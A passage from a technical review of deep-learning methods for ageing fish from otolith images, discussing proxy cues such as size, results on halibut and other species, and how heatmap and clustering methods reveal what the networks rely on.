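Martinsen and colleagues estimated age without using the otolith. They fitted a straight line relating read age to the fish's length, with a different slope for males and females, and compared it with their image network on the same 3,540 fish.

| Measure against read age | Length and sex | Otolith image and sex |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (years) | 2.37 | 1.81 |
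| Mean CV | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Exact age | 19.8% | 24.2% |
| Within one year | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The images gave better estimates, but not by much. The straight line had a lower CV against the readers than the 12 to 14% typical between readers, though Martinsen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of CV are not directly comparable. Still, without using any otolith images, the line came close to the figure that researchers often use to judge whether a network reads otoliths as well as a person, so a low CV is poor evidence that a network counts zones.

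The two sets of estimates also tended to be wrong about the same fish. The estimates had a correlation of 0.86, and their best weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the image estimate, lowered the RMSE only from 1.81 to 1.76 years. If their errors had been unrelated, combining them should have lowered the RMSE to about 1.5 years. The network may have relied on features that follow body size, so that it overestimated the age of large fish just as the straight line did. Or some of the read ages may have been wrong, in which case both methods would appear to overestimate the age of a fish that readers had aged too low.

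Godiksen and colleagues describe a study that estimated the age of plaice, a North Atlantic flatfish, from the otolith's outline alone. A program turned each image into a silhouette, aligned it and described its contour with several sets of numbers. One set, the elliptic Fourier descriptors, represents the outline as a sum of ellipses, with later ellipses adding finer detail. The program also measured length, width, height and area, so the shape data included size. The researchers tried several simple statistical models on thousands of otoliths, in age classes from 0 to "7 and older". The best model found the seven most similar otoliths in the training set and estimated age from their ages. Its estimate was within one year for about 52% of fish.

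That result is hard to judge without knowing how many fish were in each age class. If the eight classes had been equally common, guessing the same middle age for every fish would have been within one year 37.5% of the time. The model had the most trouble telling middle and older ages apart, when the outline changes less from year to year.

The specialists at the meeting judged that most networks trained only on images and ages consistently fail to identify growth zones and use measures of size instead. Young fish grow fast, so their otoliths differ clearly from one age to the next. Once fish mature, they put more energy into body weight and reproduction, and an extra year barely changes the otolith's size. The specialists' conclusion is a judgement about several studies, not an experimental result, and it may not hold equally for every species. In Greenland halibut, the fingers keep lengthening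 in old fish, and in an experiment with silhouettes, described in the next section, Ordoñez and colleagues found that outline and size were generally sufficient for the older age groups.

The usual loss function, mean squared error, makes the problem worse for old fish. If the otoliths of fish aged 18 to 26 all look alike in the small images, and the average age of these fish is 20, the network minimises its error by predicting 20 for all of them. It then underestimates a 26-year-old by six years. Martinsen and colleagues found little bias between ages 3 and 12 in males and 3 and 15 in females, but their network underestimated the ages of older fish. They attribute this to the complexity of old otoliths and the small number of old fish in the data.

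In young fish, some of the zones may remain visible after the images are shrunk. *Otolith Image Based Age Classification of Japanese Jack Mackerel Trachurus japonicus* (2026) tested networks on 1,444 otoliths from fish aged 0 to 4, using images of 299 to 380 pixels on each side. The best network matched the readers' age for 87% of the test fish and was never more than one year off. Staying within one year is easier with only five possible ages, and always answering "2" would have done so for about 76% of the fish. But that answer would have matched the readers' age for only 39%, so the network clearly learned something about age. The study does not show whether it used the outline, the texture or the zones.

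Age also leaves traces that are not visible in a photograph. Near-infrared spectroscopy measures how much infrared light an otolith absorbs at different wavelengths, without imaging the zones. Godiksen and colleagues report a typical error of about one year for Atlantic cod with this method, but poor results for two flatfish species. They add that nobody yet understands well what in the spectrum indicates age. Zheng, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fish Age Prediction using Deep Machine Learning*, predicted the ages of walleye pollock and red snapper most accurately by combining otolith images with spectra and with biological and location data, which suggests that each source added information the others lacked.

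### Pacific halibut from the surface

The IPHC can test whether networks can estimate age without the outer zones by photographing the same otolith before and after cutting. Readers still age some small trawl-survey fish from the otolith's surface, but if they count more than four years, they break and bake the otolith to reveal the compressed outer zones.

In the December 2025 report, Hutniczak trained networks on 2,696 images of cut and baked otoliths from the 2024 survey, and trained others on surface images of the same otoliths. The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in read age that the predictions account for:

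R² = 1 − Σ(read age − predicted age)² / Σ(read age − mean read age)²

R² averaged 0.80 for the surface images and 0.79 for the cut and baked ones over five training runs each. The 0.01 difference means little, because in the report's main experiment R² ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across 15 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Using all 5,557 available surface images, about twice as many, did not improve the result.

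The simplest interpretation is that networks can predict most of the variation in age without the outer zones. The otolith's size, outline and wider inner zones are all visible from the surface. If the networks trained on cut otoliths had made good use of the outer zones, they should have done better, at least for old fish.

But the result does not prove that those networks ignored the zones. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with different cues. A cut otolith shows less of the outline, so its network may have gained accuracy from the zones but lost accuracy from the reduced outline. Hutniczak had also shrunk the images from 2,548 to 400 pixels on each side, which removes any zone narrower than about 13 original pixels. Cutting and baking may have revealed outer zones that the shrinking then erased. The surface images may also contain traces of the outer zones that are too faint for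 a reader to see but that a network can detect.

R² could also hide a difference among old fish, because it covers all ages together and old fish are rare. In the collection for the report's main experiment, which used cut otoliths from 2019, only 2.6% of the fish were 21 or older, and the predictions for these fish were significantly biased. By May 2026 the collection had grown from 2,799 to 11,107 images. The networks still tended to underestimate the ages of old fish, but the bias was no longer statistically significant, so a shortage of examples was probably part of the problem.

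Hutniczak also tried giving rare ages more weight in training, but this raised the RMSE from 1.79 to 5.17 years. The report suggests that the weighting amplified errors in the ages that readers had assigned to old fish. If the small images show little difference between one old age and another, extra weight could not have helped much even if those ages were correct.

Surface images are attractive to an agency that wants ages quickly because nobody has to break and bake the otoliths. But the comparison used fish from a single year, and the IPHC had no surface images from other years to check whether the accuracy lasts.

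### Why a proxy cue can fail

A test on fish from the same year and stock cannot show what happens when growth changes. Fisheries scientists often describe growth with the von Bertalanffy function:

L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−kt))

L(t) is the length at age t, L∞ is the length the fish approaches in old age, and k is the rate at which it approaches that length. In this simple version, length is zero at age zero.

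Suppose, for illustration, that L∞ is 100 cm and a model has learned to infer age from size in a stock where k = 0.10. A 10-year-old in that stock is about 63 cm long. If conditions improve and k rises to 0.12, a 10-year-old measures 100 × (1 − e^(−1.2)), or about 70 cm. Fish in the training stock reached that length when 0.10 × t = 1.2, or at age 12, so the model estimates that the 10-year-old is 12.

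The model multiplies every age by 0.12/0.10, so it estimates a 5-year-old's age as 6 and a 20-year-old's as 24. If growth slowed to k = 0.08, it would estimate a 10-year-old's age as 8.

Such an error would be hard to notice from the model's output. Because the model converts length to age with the old growth curve, anyone who plotted length against its predicted ages would get the old curve back, with k = 0.10, and conclude that growth had not changed. Scientists would also assign the 10-year-olds to a year class born two years before them.

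Size is also a poor guide to age in old fish, even when growth is stable, because growth slows with age. With k = 0.10 in the function, a fish grows by almost 6 cm between ages 5 and 6, but by only 1.3 cm between ages 20 and 21. A 1 cm difference between two fish therefore corresponds to about two months at the younger age and about nine months at the older one.

A real network probably combines size with other cues, so its error may differ from this calculation. Otolith size also doesn't follow body length exactly, because otoliths keep growing after the body has almost stopped. But any feature that reflects how much a fish has grown, including the relative size of the nucleus, can produce the same kind of error.

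### What happens in other years and areas

The IPHC's networks are less accurate on otoliths from another year. In the December 2025 report, networks trained on otoliths from 2019 had an average RMSE of 1.80 years on other fish from 2019 and 2.56 on fish from 2024, an increase of 42%. The share of predictions within one year fell from 72% to 55%. With the larger collection of May 2026, RMSE increased by 24% for the run Hutniczak selected and 35% for the ensemble of five networks.

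Hutniczak then continued training on a fifth of the 2024 images (fine-tuning). For the selected run, this left the RMSE only 3% above its 2019 level. That figure is probably too favourable, because Hutniczak fine-tuned on the images on which the networks disagreed most and tested on the remaining 80%. Removing the hardest otoliths from the test lowers the error even if the network has learned nothing new, and the report gives no error for the original network on the same 80%. When Hutniczak chose the fine-tuning images at random, the ensemble's RMSE fell only from 2.27 to 2.23 years, although the share of predictions within one year rose from 60% to 66%.

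The loss of accuracy between years could come from changes in growth, age readings, baking or photography, although the IPHC keeps its lighting and magnification consistent. The 2024 sample may also have contained more old fish, which are harder to age. RMSE cannot separate these causes because it treats errors in both directions alike. If faster growth were the main cause, most predictions for 2024 should be too high, with larger errors for older fish.

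Hutniczak also tested whether the networks' performance on fish from a particular area depends on training with fish from that area. For each of nine management areas, the May 2026 report compares a network trained on 2,000 images from the other areas with one trained on 2,000 images from all areas. Both networks aged the same 100 fish from that area. Including local fish in the training helped slightly in areas 2C and 4D, but the network trained without them did slightly better in area 2A. Most of the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same network, and each combination was run only three times.

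Hutniczak concludes that the networks learned features that largely carry over from one area to another. This is reassuring about new areas, but it is weak evidence that those features are the annual zones. Local fish made up only part of the second network's training set, and a network that estimates age from size could not apply a separate growth rate to each area unless it could infer from the image where the fish came from. Without that information, two networks that relied on size would have learned much the same average relationship between size and age, and would have made similar errors wherever fish grew unusually fast or slowly.

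## What did heatmaps show in the Greenland halibut study?

Two teams trained networks on the same Norwegian archive of Greenland halibut otoliths, but only the later team made heatmaps. Moen and colleagues built the earlier network from Inception v3, a 48-layer design for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. They also tried several other designs, and most of the preliminary results differed by less than 10%.

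The network that Moen and colleagues trained had a typical error (RMSE) of 1.65 years on right otoliths and 1.81 years on left ones, which lack the long growth axis that readers use. A network that depended heavily on the outer zones would probably have done much worse on the left otoliths, though this is weak evidence. Predicted age also correlated closely with the otolith's area in the image, which is stronger evidence. This correlation appeared even though the team had split photographs of otolith pairs and rescaled the halves by different amounts, which should have made size a less reliable cue.

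Ordoñez and colleagues wanted to find out which features such a network uses. They trained a new 19-layer network, called VGG19, to sort right otoliths into 26 age classes, rather than examining Moen and colleagues' network. Its RMSE was 1.69 years, compared with 1.65 for the earlier network, and its mean CV against the readers was 9.0%, compared with 8.97%. With only 165 test fish, chance could easily shift the RMSE by 0.1 years, so the two networks were about equally accurate. Both also underestimated the ages of old fish. But two networks can make similar errors for different reasons, so the heatmaps apply only to the VGG19 network.

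### Three versions of every otolith

Ordoñez and colleagues had 3,945 images of right otoliths and used 3,780 for training and 165 for testing. They prepared three versions of each image and trained a separate network on each version:

- **Original:** the photograph, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels.
- **Silhouette:** the otolith in plain white on a black background, which keeps only outline and size.
- **Size-standardised:** the otolith with its inner structure on a black background, rescaled so that every otolith has the same height.

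The otolith's inner structure would not be necessary for predicting age if the silhouette network did as well as the original one, and size would not be necessary if the size-standardised network did as well.

The researchers compared the networks' CVs in four age groups: juveniles (1 to 4 years), adolescents (5 to 9), young adults (10 to 13) and adults (14 to 26). The test set had only about 40 fish per group on average, so they also calculated the CVs for the training images, although a network can partly memorise those. They removed outliers from each group before averaging, so the CVs leave out some of the worst disagreements between network and reader.

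The networks differed most clearly on juveniles, where the one trained on original images did best and the one trained on silhouettes did worst. The pattern was the same but weaker for adolescents and adults. For young adults, removing either the inner structure or the size made no visible difference. Ordoñez and colleagues concluded that the inner structure matters most in the youngest fish and that outline and size are generally enough in older ones.

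The CV exaggerates this contrast because it divides by age. A one-year disagreement between a reader and the network gives a CV of 28% if their estimates are 2 and 3 years, but only 3.4% if they are 20 and 21. The same loss of accuracy in years therefore looks about eight times larger in the younger fish. An RMSE for each age group would show whether the network really lost less accuracy on the older fish.

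The silhouettes were also "sufficient" only in the sense that they worked about as well as the shrunken photographs, and even the network trained on those photographs underestimated the ages of old fish. The result therefore does not show that a silhouette contains as much information about an old fish's age as the full-size photograph that a reader sees.

### A sufficient cue and a cue that the network uses

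The silhouette experiment shows what a network can learn from outline and size alone. The network trained on the original photographs also had other information and may have relied on that instead.

Two imaginary networks could have the same mean squared error of 2.25 (an RMSE of 1.5 years) even though network A estimates age only from otolith size and network B only from the texture inside the otolith. Training a new network on silhouettes would give the same result whether the original network was A or B, so a researcher could not use that experiment to tell them apart.

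Changing the images given to networks A and B can show which one relies on otolith size. Suppose the fish's ages have a standard deviation of 4 years, and the researcher resizes each otolith to match that of another fish chosen at random. Network A now in effect predicts the other fish's age, so its mean squared error rises to about 4² + 4² + 2.25 = 34.25, while network B's stays at 2.25.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls the ratio of these errors model reliance (MR):

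MR(f) = expected loss of f with the cue scrambled / expected loss of f with the cue intact

The ratio is about 15 for A and 1 for B. The researcher scrambles the cue by swapping sizes between fish instead of inventing new ones, because the cue has to become uninformative without its overall distribution changing.

Retraining without a cue instead measures what *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) calls algorithmic reliance. The drawback is that accuracy will not fall if other cues in the data correlate with the missing one. This is a serious problem for otoliths, because size, outline, the relative size of the nucleus and often brightness all change with age. Moen and colleagues' proposal to train on randomly scaled otoliths has the same limitation. If accuracy did not fall, that would show that a network can do without size, but their existing network might still depend on it.

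*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) also reports experiments in which useful cues went unused. When several features are available, training may strengthen one and suppress others, sometimes even features that predict the answer perfectly. The strengthened feature tends to be the one that was easiest to extract from the untrained network. In a shrunken otolith photograph, that is more likely to be the outline or size than faint texture. It is therefore plausible that the network trained on original photographs used the outline, but Ordoñez and colleagues did not measure this.

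The silhouette network was worse at ageing juveniles than the network trained on original photographs. Unless the difference came from chance variation between training runs, the original network must have used something the silhouettes lacked, which could have been the nucleus, other inner structure, brightness or the background. The size-standardised images also had no background, yet the network trained on them did better on juveniles than the silhouette network, which points to something inside the otolith. The evidence that the original network used the inside of young otoliths is stronger than the evidence that it used only the outline of old ones, because a fall in accuracy after retraining is more informative than no change.

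A more direct test would be to give silhouettes to the network trained on photographs. But that network wasn't trained on silhouettes, so its predictions might reflect the unfamiliar images more than the loss of the inner structure. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that this matters for convolutional networks. When researchers removed parts of images, the predictions of ordinary convolutional networks changed at quite different rates from those of networks trained on images with missing parts. For vision transformers, the two rates were much the same. Researchers could therefore probably remove parts of the otolith and test the original network directly if it were a transformer. VGG19 is convolutional, so Ordoñez and colleagues had to choose between giving it unfamiliar images and studying a different network.

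### From heatmaps to clusters

Ordoñez and colleagues also examined their networks with heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), using the rule that keeps only positive contributions. They left out the silhouettes because relevance in those images only varied along the outline. They still had thousands of heatmaps, too many to compare by eye, so they sorted them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

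Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced SpRAy to find shortcuts in large collections of images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended signals, and a network can similarly rely on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that not every image contains the shortcut. A few heatmaps may therefore not show it, so SpRAy groups similar heatmaps and a person inspects each group.

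Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses. The heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

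Ordoñez and colleagues cropped each heatmap tightly around the otolith, resized the crops to the same dimensions, and summed the relevance scores within small blocks to produce a 56 × 56 grid for each. This made the clustering faster and less sensitive to noise in single pixels.

The next step measures how similar the heatmaps are. Each one becomes a list of 3,136 numbers, one per cell. A common measure of similarity, which Delzer and Bender describe, is

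sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists for fish i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the lists diverge. The program links each heatmap only to the k heatmaps most similar to it and sets the other similarities to zero. Ordoñez and colleagues set k to log(n) for n heatmaps, which is about 7 for 1,000 heatmaps if the logarithm is natural.

The result is a network of links, and spectral clustering looks for parts of it that have many links inside them and few between them. It uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

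L = I − D⁻¹S

S contains the similarities, D contains each heatmap's total similarity to its neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short set of coordinates. Heatmaps in the same densely linked group get similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering program can separate the groups.

The eigenvalues can also indicate the number of clusters. If the links formed three completely separate parts, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. With real heatmaps, the number of eigenvalues close to zero before a large jump, called an eigengap, suggests the number of clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used eigengaps to find unexpected strategies. Ordoñez and colleagues instead fixed the number of clusters at two and analysed two neighbouring age groups at a time, to see whether the heatmaps would separate by age.

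They scored the separation by comparing the clusters with the age groups that the network had predicted. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a cluster that belongs to the matching age group, with recall, the share of that age group that ended up in the cluster:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Age groups compared | F1, original images | F1, size-standardised images |
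|---|---|---|
| Juveniles and adolescents | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Adolescents and young adults | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Young adults and adults | 0.66 | 0.74 |

A score of 1 means perfect separation. If two age groups were equally common, assigning heatmaps to them at random would give a score of about 0.5. The heatmaps of juveniles and adolescents therefore differed clearly, while those of adolescents and young adults hardly separated in the original images. The comparison used predicted ages, so the scores do not measure whether the predictions were right.

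All three scores were higher for the size-standardised images. Ordoñez and colleagues suggest that the network trained on them had learned more distinct patterns for different ages. But those images also had a uniform black background, and the study had no version that removed the background and left the otolith unchanged. Either the standardised size or the black background could have made the heatmaps easier to separate.

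Fixing the number of clusters at two limited what the analysis could find. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. Suppose that, in a set of 2,000 fish, the network had aged 50 by the darkness of their photographs. Those 50 might have formed their own cluster if more clusters had been allowed, but with only two they would probably have been grouped with other fish, and the F1 score would hardly have changed.

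### What the average heatmaps highlighted

Ordoñez and colleagues averaged the 56 × 56 heatmaps of all fish with the same predicted age to see which parts of the otolith the network relied on at different ages. They did no further alignment because the otoliths were all oriented with the front (anterior) end at the top.

In both versions of the images, the nucleus and the outer edge best distinguished neighbouring age groups. In the original images, relevance for juveniles was high at the left corner of the nucleus, while for adolescents it was more concentrated in the centre of the nucleus and towards the front of the otolith. Ordoñez and colleagues concluded from this and the poor results from silhouettes that the nucleus was a key feature in the youngest fish. This is biologically reasonable because the nucleus takes up much more of a young otolith than of an old one.

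The differences between the older groups were harder to see. In the original images, relevance seemed more concentrated in the nucleus in young adults, and in the rear edge and the upper parts of the fingers in adults. In the size-standardised images, the rear edge again stood out in adults, while relevance in young adults was mainly in the nucleus and along the dorsal side (towards the fish's back).

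The relevance at the rear edge puzzled Ordoñez and colleagues. The right otolith hardly grows there in older fish, so a biologist would expect little evidence of age at that edge. They suggested checking whether a more accurate network would give the same result. The network might also have used the rear edge as a fixed point for measuring how far the front had grown, which would make the edge relevant even though it barely changes with age. An average heatmap cannot distinguish this from a mistake by the network or a distortion from the LRP rule, which a later section discusses.

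The published average heatmaps cover only the four most commonly predicted ages in each group. Each map is scaled to its own maximum, so the maps can show where relevance was highest at a given age, but not whether the outer edge contributed more to the score at age 15 than at age 8.

The network trained on size-standardised images also never predicted an age of 12, although it predicted 10, 11 and 13. A network that counted zones would have no obvious reason to skip 12, but a classifier that learns a separate score for each age can skip it if otoliths of 12-year-old fish always look slightly more like those of a neighbouring age.

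### Could the average maps have shown the annual zones?

Ordoñez and colleagues report that the networks predicted age reasonably well without any increased relevance on the annual zones. The researchers expected this because shrinking the photographs had blurred the zones. The networks probably did not count the narrow outer zones, but the main evidence for this is the lost detail in the photographs. The average heatmaps add little evidence because they could hardly have shown relevance on individual zones.

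The heatmap grid is too coarse to show each annual zone in old fish. Each zone needs at least two cells to show a peak and a dip in relevance. Suppose the distance from the nucleus to the front edge covers 60% of the cropped map's height, or about 34 of its 56 cells. A 20-year-old fish would then have an average of 1.7 cells per zone, and fewer near the edge. A 10-year-old would have about 3.4, so some of its inner zones could appear in its own heatmap if they were still visible after the image was shrunk.

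Averaging would then remove most of this detail because the zones are in different places in different fish. Suppose the network gave high relevance to every third cell along the growth axis. In one fish the peaks fall on cells 1, 4 and 7, in another on cells 2, 5 and 8, and in a third on cells 3, 6 and 9. Each map has clear stripes, but their average is the same in every cell. Small differences in growth would have the same effect across dozens of fish.

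Individual heatmaps at full resolution would be better evidence. The study's supplement shows some, but Ordoñez and colleagues refer to the averages when they say that the zones had no increased relevance. A biologist could lay a reader's dots over each map and compare the relevance on the zones with that just beside them, at least for inner zones that are still visible.

For the original images of older fish, the average maps also showed relevance inside the otolith, between the nucleus and the front edge, where readers count zones. The network may have responded to blurred texture left by the zones, but it could equally have responded to the area's thickness or darkness. The maps for size-standardised images did not show this relevance, possibly because it was related to size or because the network for those images had learned to use different cues.

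### Do the clusters reflect the network's strategy?

The F1 scores show that the heatmaps of juveniles and adolescents look different, but the network may have used the same evidence for both. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it also separates maps that show the same feature in different places.

In a simplified map with three cells, the edge of a round juvenile otolith might pass through the first cell and the edge of a lobed older one through the second. If the network relies entirely on the edge in both fish, their maps are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between them is 2, the largest possible when each map divides one unit of relevance among its cells. If the network responds only to the brightness of the first cell in another juvenile and ignores the outline, that map is also (1, 0, 0), so its distance from the first juvenile's map is zero. SpRAy would group the two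 juveniles even though the network used different cues for them, and would separate the two fish for which it used the same cue.

Real heatmaps are more complicated, but the outline and the relative size of the nucleus do change between the juvenile and adolescent stages, which could produce such clusters. The average maps matched these growth changes, and Ordoñez and colleagues regarded this as a sign of consistency. However, a heatmap that only traced the edges in each image would match them too.

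Clustering the images themselves in the same way would be a useful check. If silhouettes or shrunken photographs of juveniles and adolescents also separated with an F1 score of about 0.9, the heatmap clusters would be little evidence of how the network works. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their heatmap clusters with clusters of the raw images. They also used SpRAy mainly within a single class, such as "horse", where different clusters are more likely to reflect different strategies. The closest equivalent for otoliths would be to cluster the heatmaps of fish with the same predicted age and check whether the clusters differed in photography, survey year or size.

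Resizing the heatmaps also removed information about the otoliths' original size. After cropping, every otolith filled a map of the same dimensions, so neither the clusters nor the averages could show whether the VGG19 network relied on size, which Moen and colleagues had identified as a major feature in their network. Relevance at the edge would be consistent with the network using the otolith's size, its fingers, or both.

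### Does the study rule out artefacts?

The evidence from Ordoñez and colleagues makes it plausible that the networks relied on real features of the otolith and not on artefacts of photography. It does not verify this, although they conclude that they "verified" it.

The heatmaps could not reveal artefacts in the background because Ordoñez and colleagues had removed the background before the analysis. They cropped the maps, in their words, "to eliminate contributions from background noise". That is reasonable for comparing patterns within otoliths, but background relevance is exactly what a search for artefacts needs to examine. A simple measure would have been the share of relevance that fell outside the otolith before cropping:

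background share = sum of Rᵢ over background pixels / sum of Rᵢ over all pixels

The study does not report what share of each heatmap's total fell on the background. A share close to zero in every fish would have been good evidence that the network ignored the background. If the share had been 30%, cropping would have removed that part of the map, and scaling each average map to its own maximum would have hidden the drop in the total.

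The archive contained at least one plausible background artefact. When Moen and colleagues split the photographs of pairs, some halves kept a sliver of the other otolith, usually no more than 30 pixels wide. Large otoliths may be more likely to leave a sliver, which would have made it a cue to age. The sliver lay outside the outline of the right otolith, so cropping would generally have removed it from the heatmaps.

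Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a cue at the edge of their images. They had padded photographs to make them square, and their neural network learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding, which usually continued a plain blue sky. They missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand, and found it only when SpRAy separated the aeroplane heatmaps into distinct groups. If they had cropped the heatmaps to the aeroplanes, SpRAy would not have revealed the cue either.

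They then tested what the heatmaps had suggested by altering the images. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Removing the source tag greatly weakened the horse classifier's evidence for "horse", and adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Ordoñez and colleagues made no comparable change to the images they gave to their trained networks.

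Artefacts can also affect the otolith itself. A weak lamp darkens the whole otolith, and a heatmap cannot show whether relevance there came from the lamp or from the otolith's thickness. Delzer and Bender explain that ordinary heatmaps make it hard to separate overlapping cues, especially those that cover the whole image, such as a colour cast. They suggest applying SpRAy to relevance scores from a deeper layer of the network, where different filters may respond to the different cues. They found that SpRAy still worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images were exceptions to the link between the shortcut and the answer.

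The LRP rule could also have kept an artefact out of the heatmaps. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. When an unsmiling face had a bold watermark, the heatmap showed the watermark as evidence against "not smiling". The rule that Ordoñez and colleagues used leaves out negative contributions, so their maps might not have shown a lighting effect that only counted against the predicted age.

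The retrained networks support their conclusion better. The size-standardised images had no background, and the network trained on them still agreed reasonably well with the readers. The silhouettes also removed all differences in brightness within the otolith, yet the results for older fish hardly changed. A network can therefore predict age from the otolith without the background and, in older fish, largely without differences in brightness. This makes it less likely that the original network needed an artefact, but it may still have used one, since a network can learn an easy artefact even when biological features would be enough.

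Blanking the background can create a new cue. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) found this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Like the halibut study, theirs combined retraining, silhouette-like images and LRP with the positive-only rule. They used 990 brain scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. Networks trained on ordinary scans averaged 71% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82% with skull-stripping, a common step in which software removes everything outside the brain. Reducing the stripped scans to pure black and white had little effect, with accuracies of 78 to 82% depending on the threshold.

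In the heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance was at the boundary of the brain tissue. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that skull-stripping had introduced a sharp contour that the networks used as a shortcut. The contour still carried biological information, because the disease shrinks the brain, but that step had made it unusually easy to use.

The same could have happened with the otoliths. A black background gives the otolith a sharper outline than it has in many photographs, so a network trained on such images may rely on the outline more than the original network did. The silhouettes also keep one artefact of photography, since the otolith's size in the image still varies with its distance from the camera.

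Tinauer and colleagues also compared their networks' heatmaps and found that networks with similar accuracy had maps that overlapped only in part. The maps for stripped scans in black and white had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for stripped scans in grey. The voxels (three-dimensional pixels) with the top 10% of relevance in each map shared only 15 to 17% of the total area they covered together. Ordoñez and colleagues could have made the same comparison between their original and silhouette networks. If the original network's relevance had been mostly along the outline in older fish, that would have strengthened the case that it used the outline.

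Ordoñez and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say heatmaps have no ground truth, so they could not tell whether the patterns from the original or the size-standardised images were more relevant. They suggest altering the highlighted regions and measuring how the predictions change, but did not do this. They also recommend comparing LRP with other heatmap methods.

Ordoñez and colleagues also warn that any bias in the read ages could carry over to the heatmaps. If readers had consistently missed the crowded zones at the edge, the network would have learned to assign those otoliths ages that were too low, and a faithful heatmap would show the evidence for the wrong age. They suggest training on chemically marked fish such as those in Albert's trial. The 29 usable otoliths from that trial are far too few to train a network like VGG19, but they could help to test one.

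## What have later otolith studies found?

Ordoñez and colleagues used one heatmap method and drew most of their conclusions from averages, whereas Martinsen and colleagues compared five methods and looked at heatmaps of individual fish. Martinsen's team had 4,243 images of Greenland halibut otoliths from the Norwegian archive, scaled every otolith to the same height, and shrank the images from 600 × 600 to 256 × 256 pixels.

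Their network used Xception, a convolutional design with relatively few weights, and predicted age as a number. Female halibut live longer than males, so the network had separate outputs for males, females and fish of unknown sex. Each output weighted the same image features differently. The predicted age and heatmap for an otolith can therefore change with the sex entered. The heatmap scores only pixels, so it cannot show how many years of the predicted age came from the sex entered.

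Martinsen and colleagues divided the 3,540 fish of known sex into ten test sets and trained a separate network of the same design for each. The typical error (RMSE) ranged from 1.68 to 2.00 years, so the 1.69 years that Ordoñez and colleagues measured on a single test set does not show that their network was better. Heatmaps could also vary between training runs, but Martinsen and colleagues do not report whether their ten networks produced similar ones.

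### What the five methods highlighted

The first comparison used four otoliths from different age groups.

| Method | What the heatmaps looked like |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Noisy and hard to interpret |
| Baseline gradients | Noisy and hard to interpret |
| Integrated gradients | Fewer bright spots than the plain gradient |
| Guided backpropagation | Clear emphasis on the otolith's contour |
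| Integrated guided gradients | Much like guided backpropagation, but smoother in the two youngest fish |

Baseline gradients and integrated guided gradients are probably the two variations on existing methods that Martinsen proposed in the thesis a year earlier. Like integrated gradients, both compare the otolith image with an uninformative baseline.

Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients gave different heatmaps for the same network and photographs. A biologist who saw only the guided backpropagation maps might conclude that the network judged age by the otolith's outline, but the integrated gradients maps suggest something else. Martinsen and colleagues attribute such differences to the rules of thumb behind each method.

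They then applied integrated gradients to one otolith of each age from 1 to 26. The annual zones did not stand out. They had expected this because the zones are hard to count in small images. They saw a stripe-like pattern in fish aged 3 to 16, which they interpreted as the fingers at the otolith's edge. They also saw high relevance in the nucleus in fish aged 9 to 26. They concluded that the network probably used the fingers and the relative size of the nucleus.

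The stripes are weak evidence that the model relies on the fingers. According to the same paper, otoliths of fish aged 1 to 4 are roughly circular and have no fingers, and fingers are most prominent from age 14. The stripes therefore appeared in some fish too young to have fingers, and were no longer apparent in the oldest fish, whose fingers are clearest.

The black baseline image that Martinsen and colleagues used could also have produced stripes, because it tends to give light bands more relevance than dark ones. If the average gradient were the same everywhere, a light band with a brightness of 0.8 would get four times as much relevance as a dark band with a brightness of 0.2, and the heatmap would reproduce the light and dark pattern of the photograph.

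The high relevance in the nucleus is harder to explain this way, because the nucleus is dark. To stand out on the map, it needs much larger gradients than its lighter surroundings. This makes it more likely that the network responded to the nucleus, but the map cannot show whether the network responded to the nucleus's size, position or darkness.

Ordoñez and colleagues had also found high relevance in the nucleus, though mainly in younger fish. The two studies used different networks, loss functions and heatmap methods, so their partial agreement is some support for the nucleus as a cue. Using the nucleus would also make sense when images have a standard height, because its relative size is then one of the few remaining clues to how large the otolith was.

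The baseline also affected what the maps explained. A network trained to predict age tends to predict roughly the average age of the training fish when an image is uninformative. To prevent this, Martinsen and colleagues added 50 black images labelled as age zero to the data. Their maps therefore explain roughly the whole predicted age, whereas Letzgus and colleagues recommend explaining the difference from a nearby reference age.

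Martinsen and colleagues found the maps difficult to interpret and called their interpretation subjective. They suggest that a halibut otolith has no single strong sign of age, so the network has to combine many weak ones, which spreads relevance across the image. This is plausible, but a noisy heatmap is not good evidence for it, since guided backpropagation gave much cleaner maps. They also point out that the stripes were not visible in the earlier study, where averaging over many fish had smoothed them out.

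### Grad-CAM on Baltic herring

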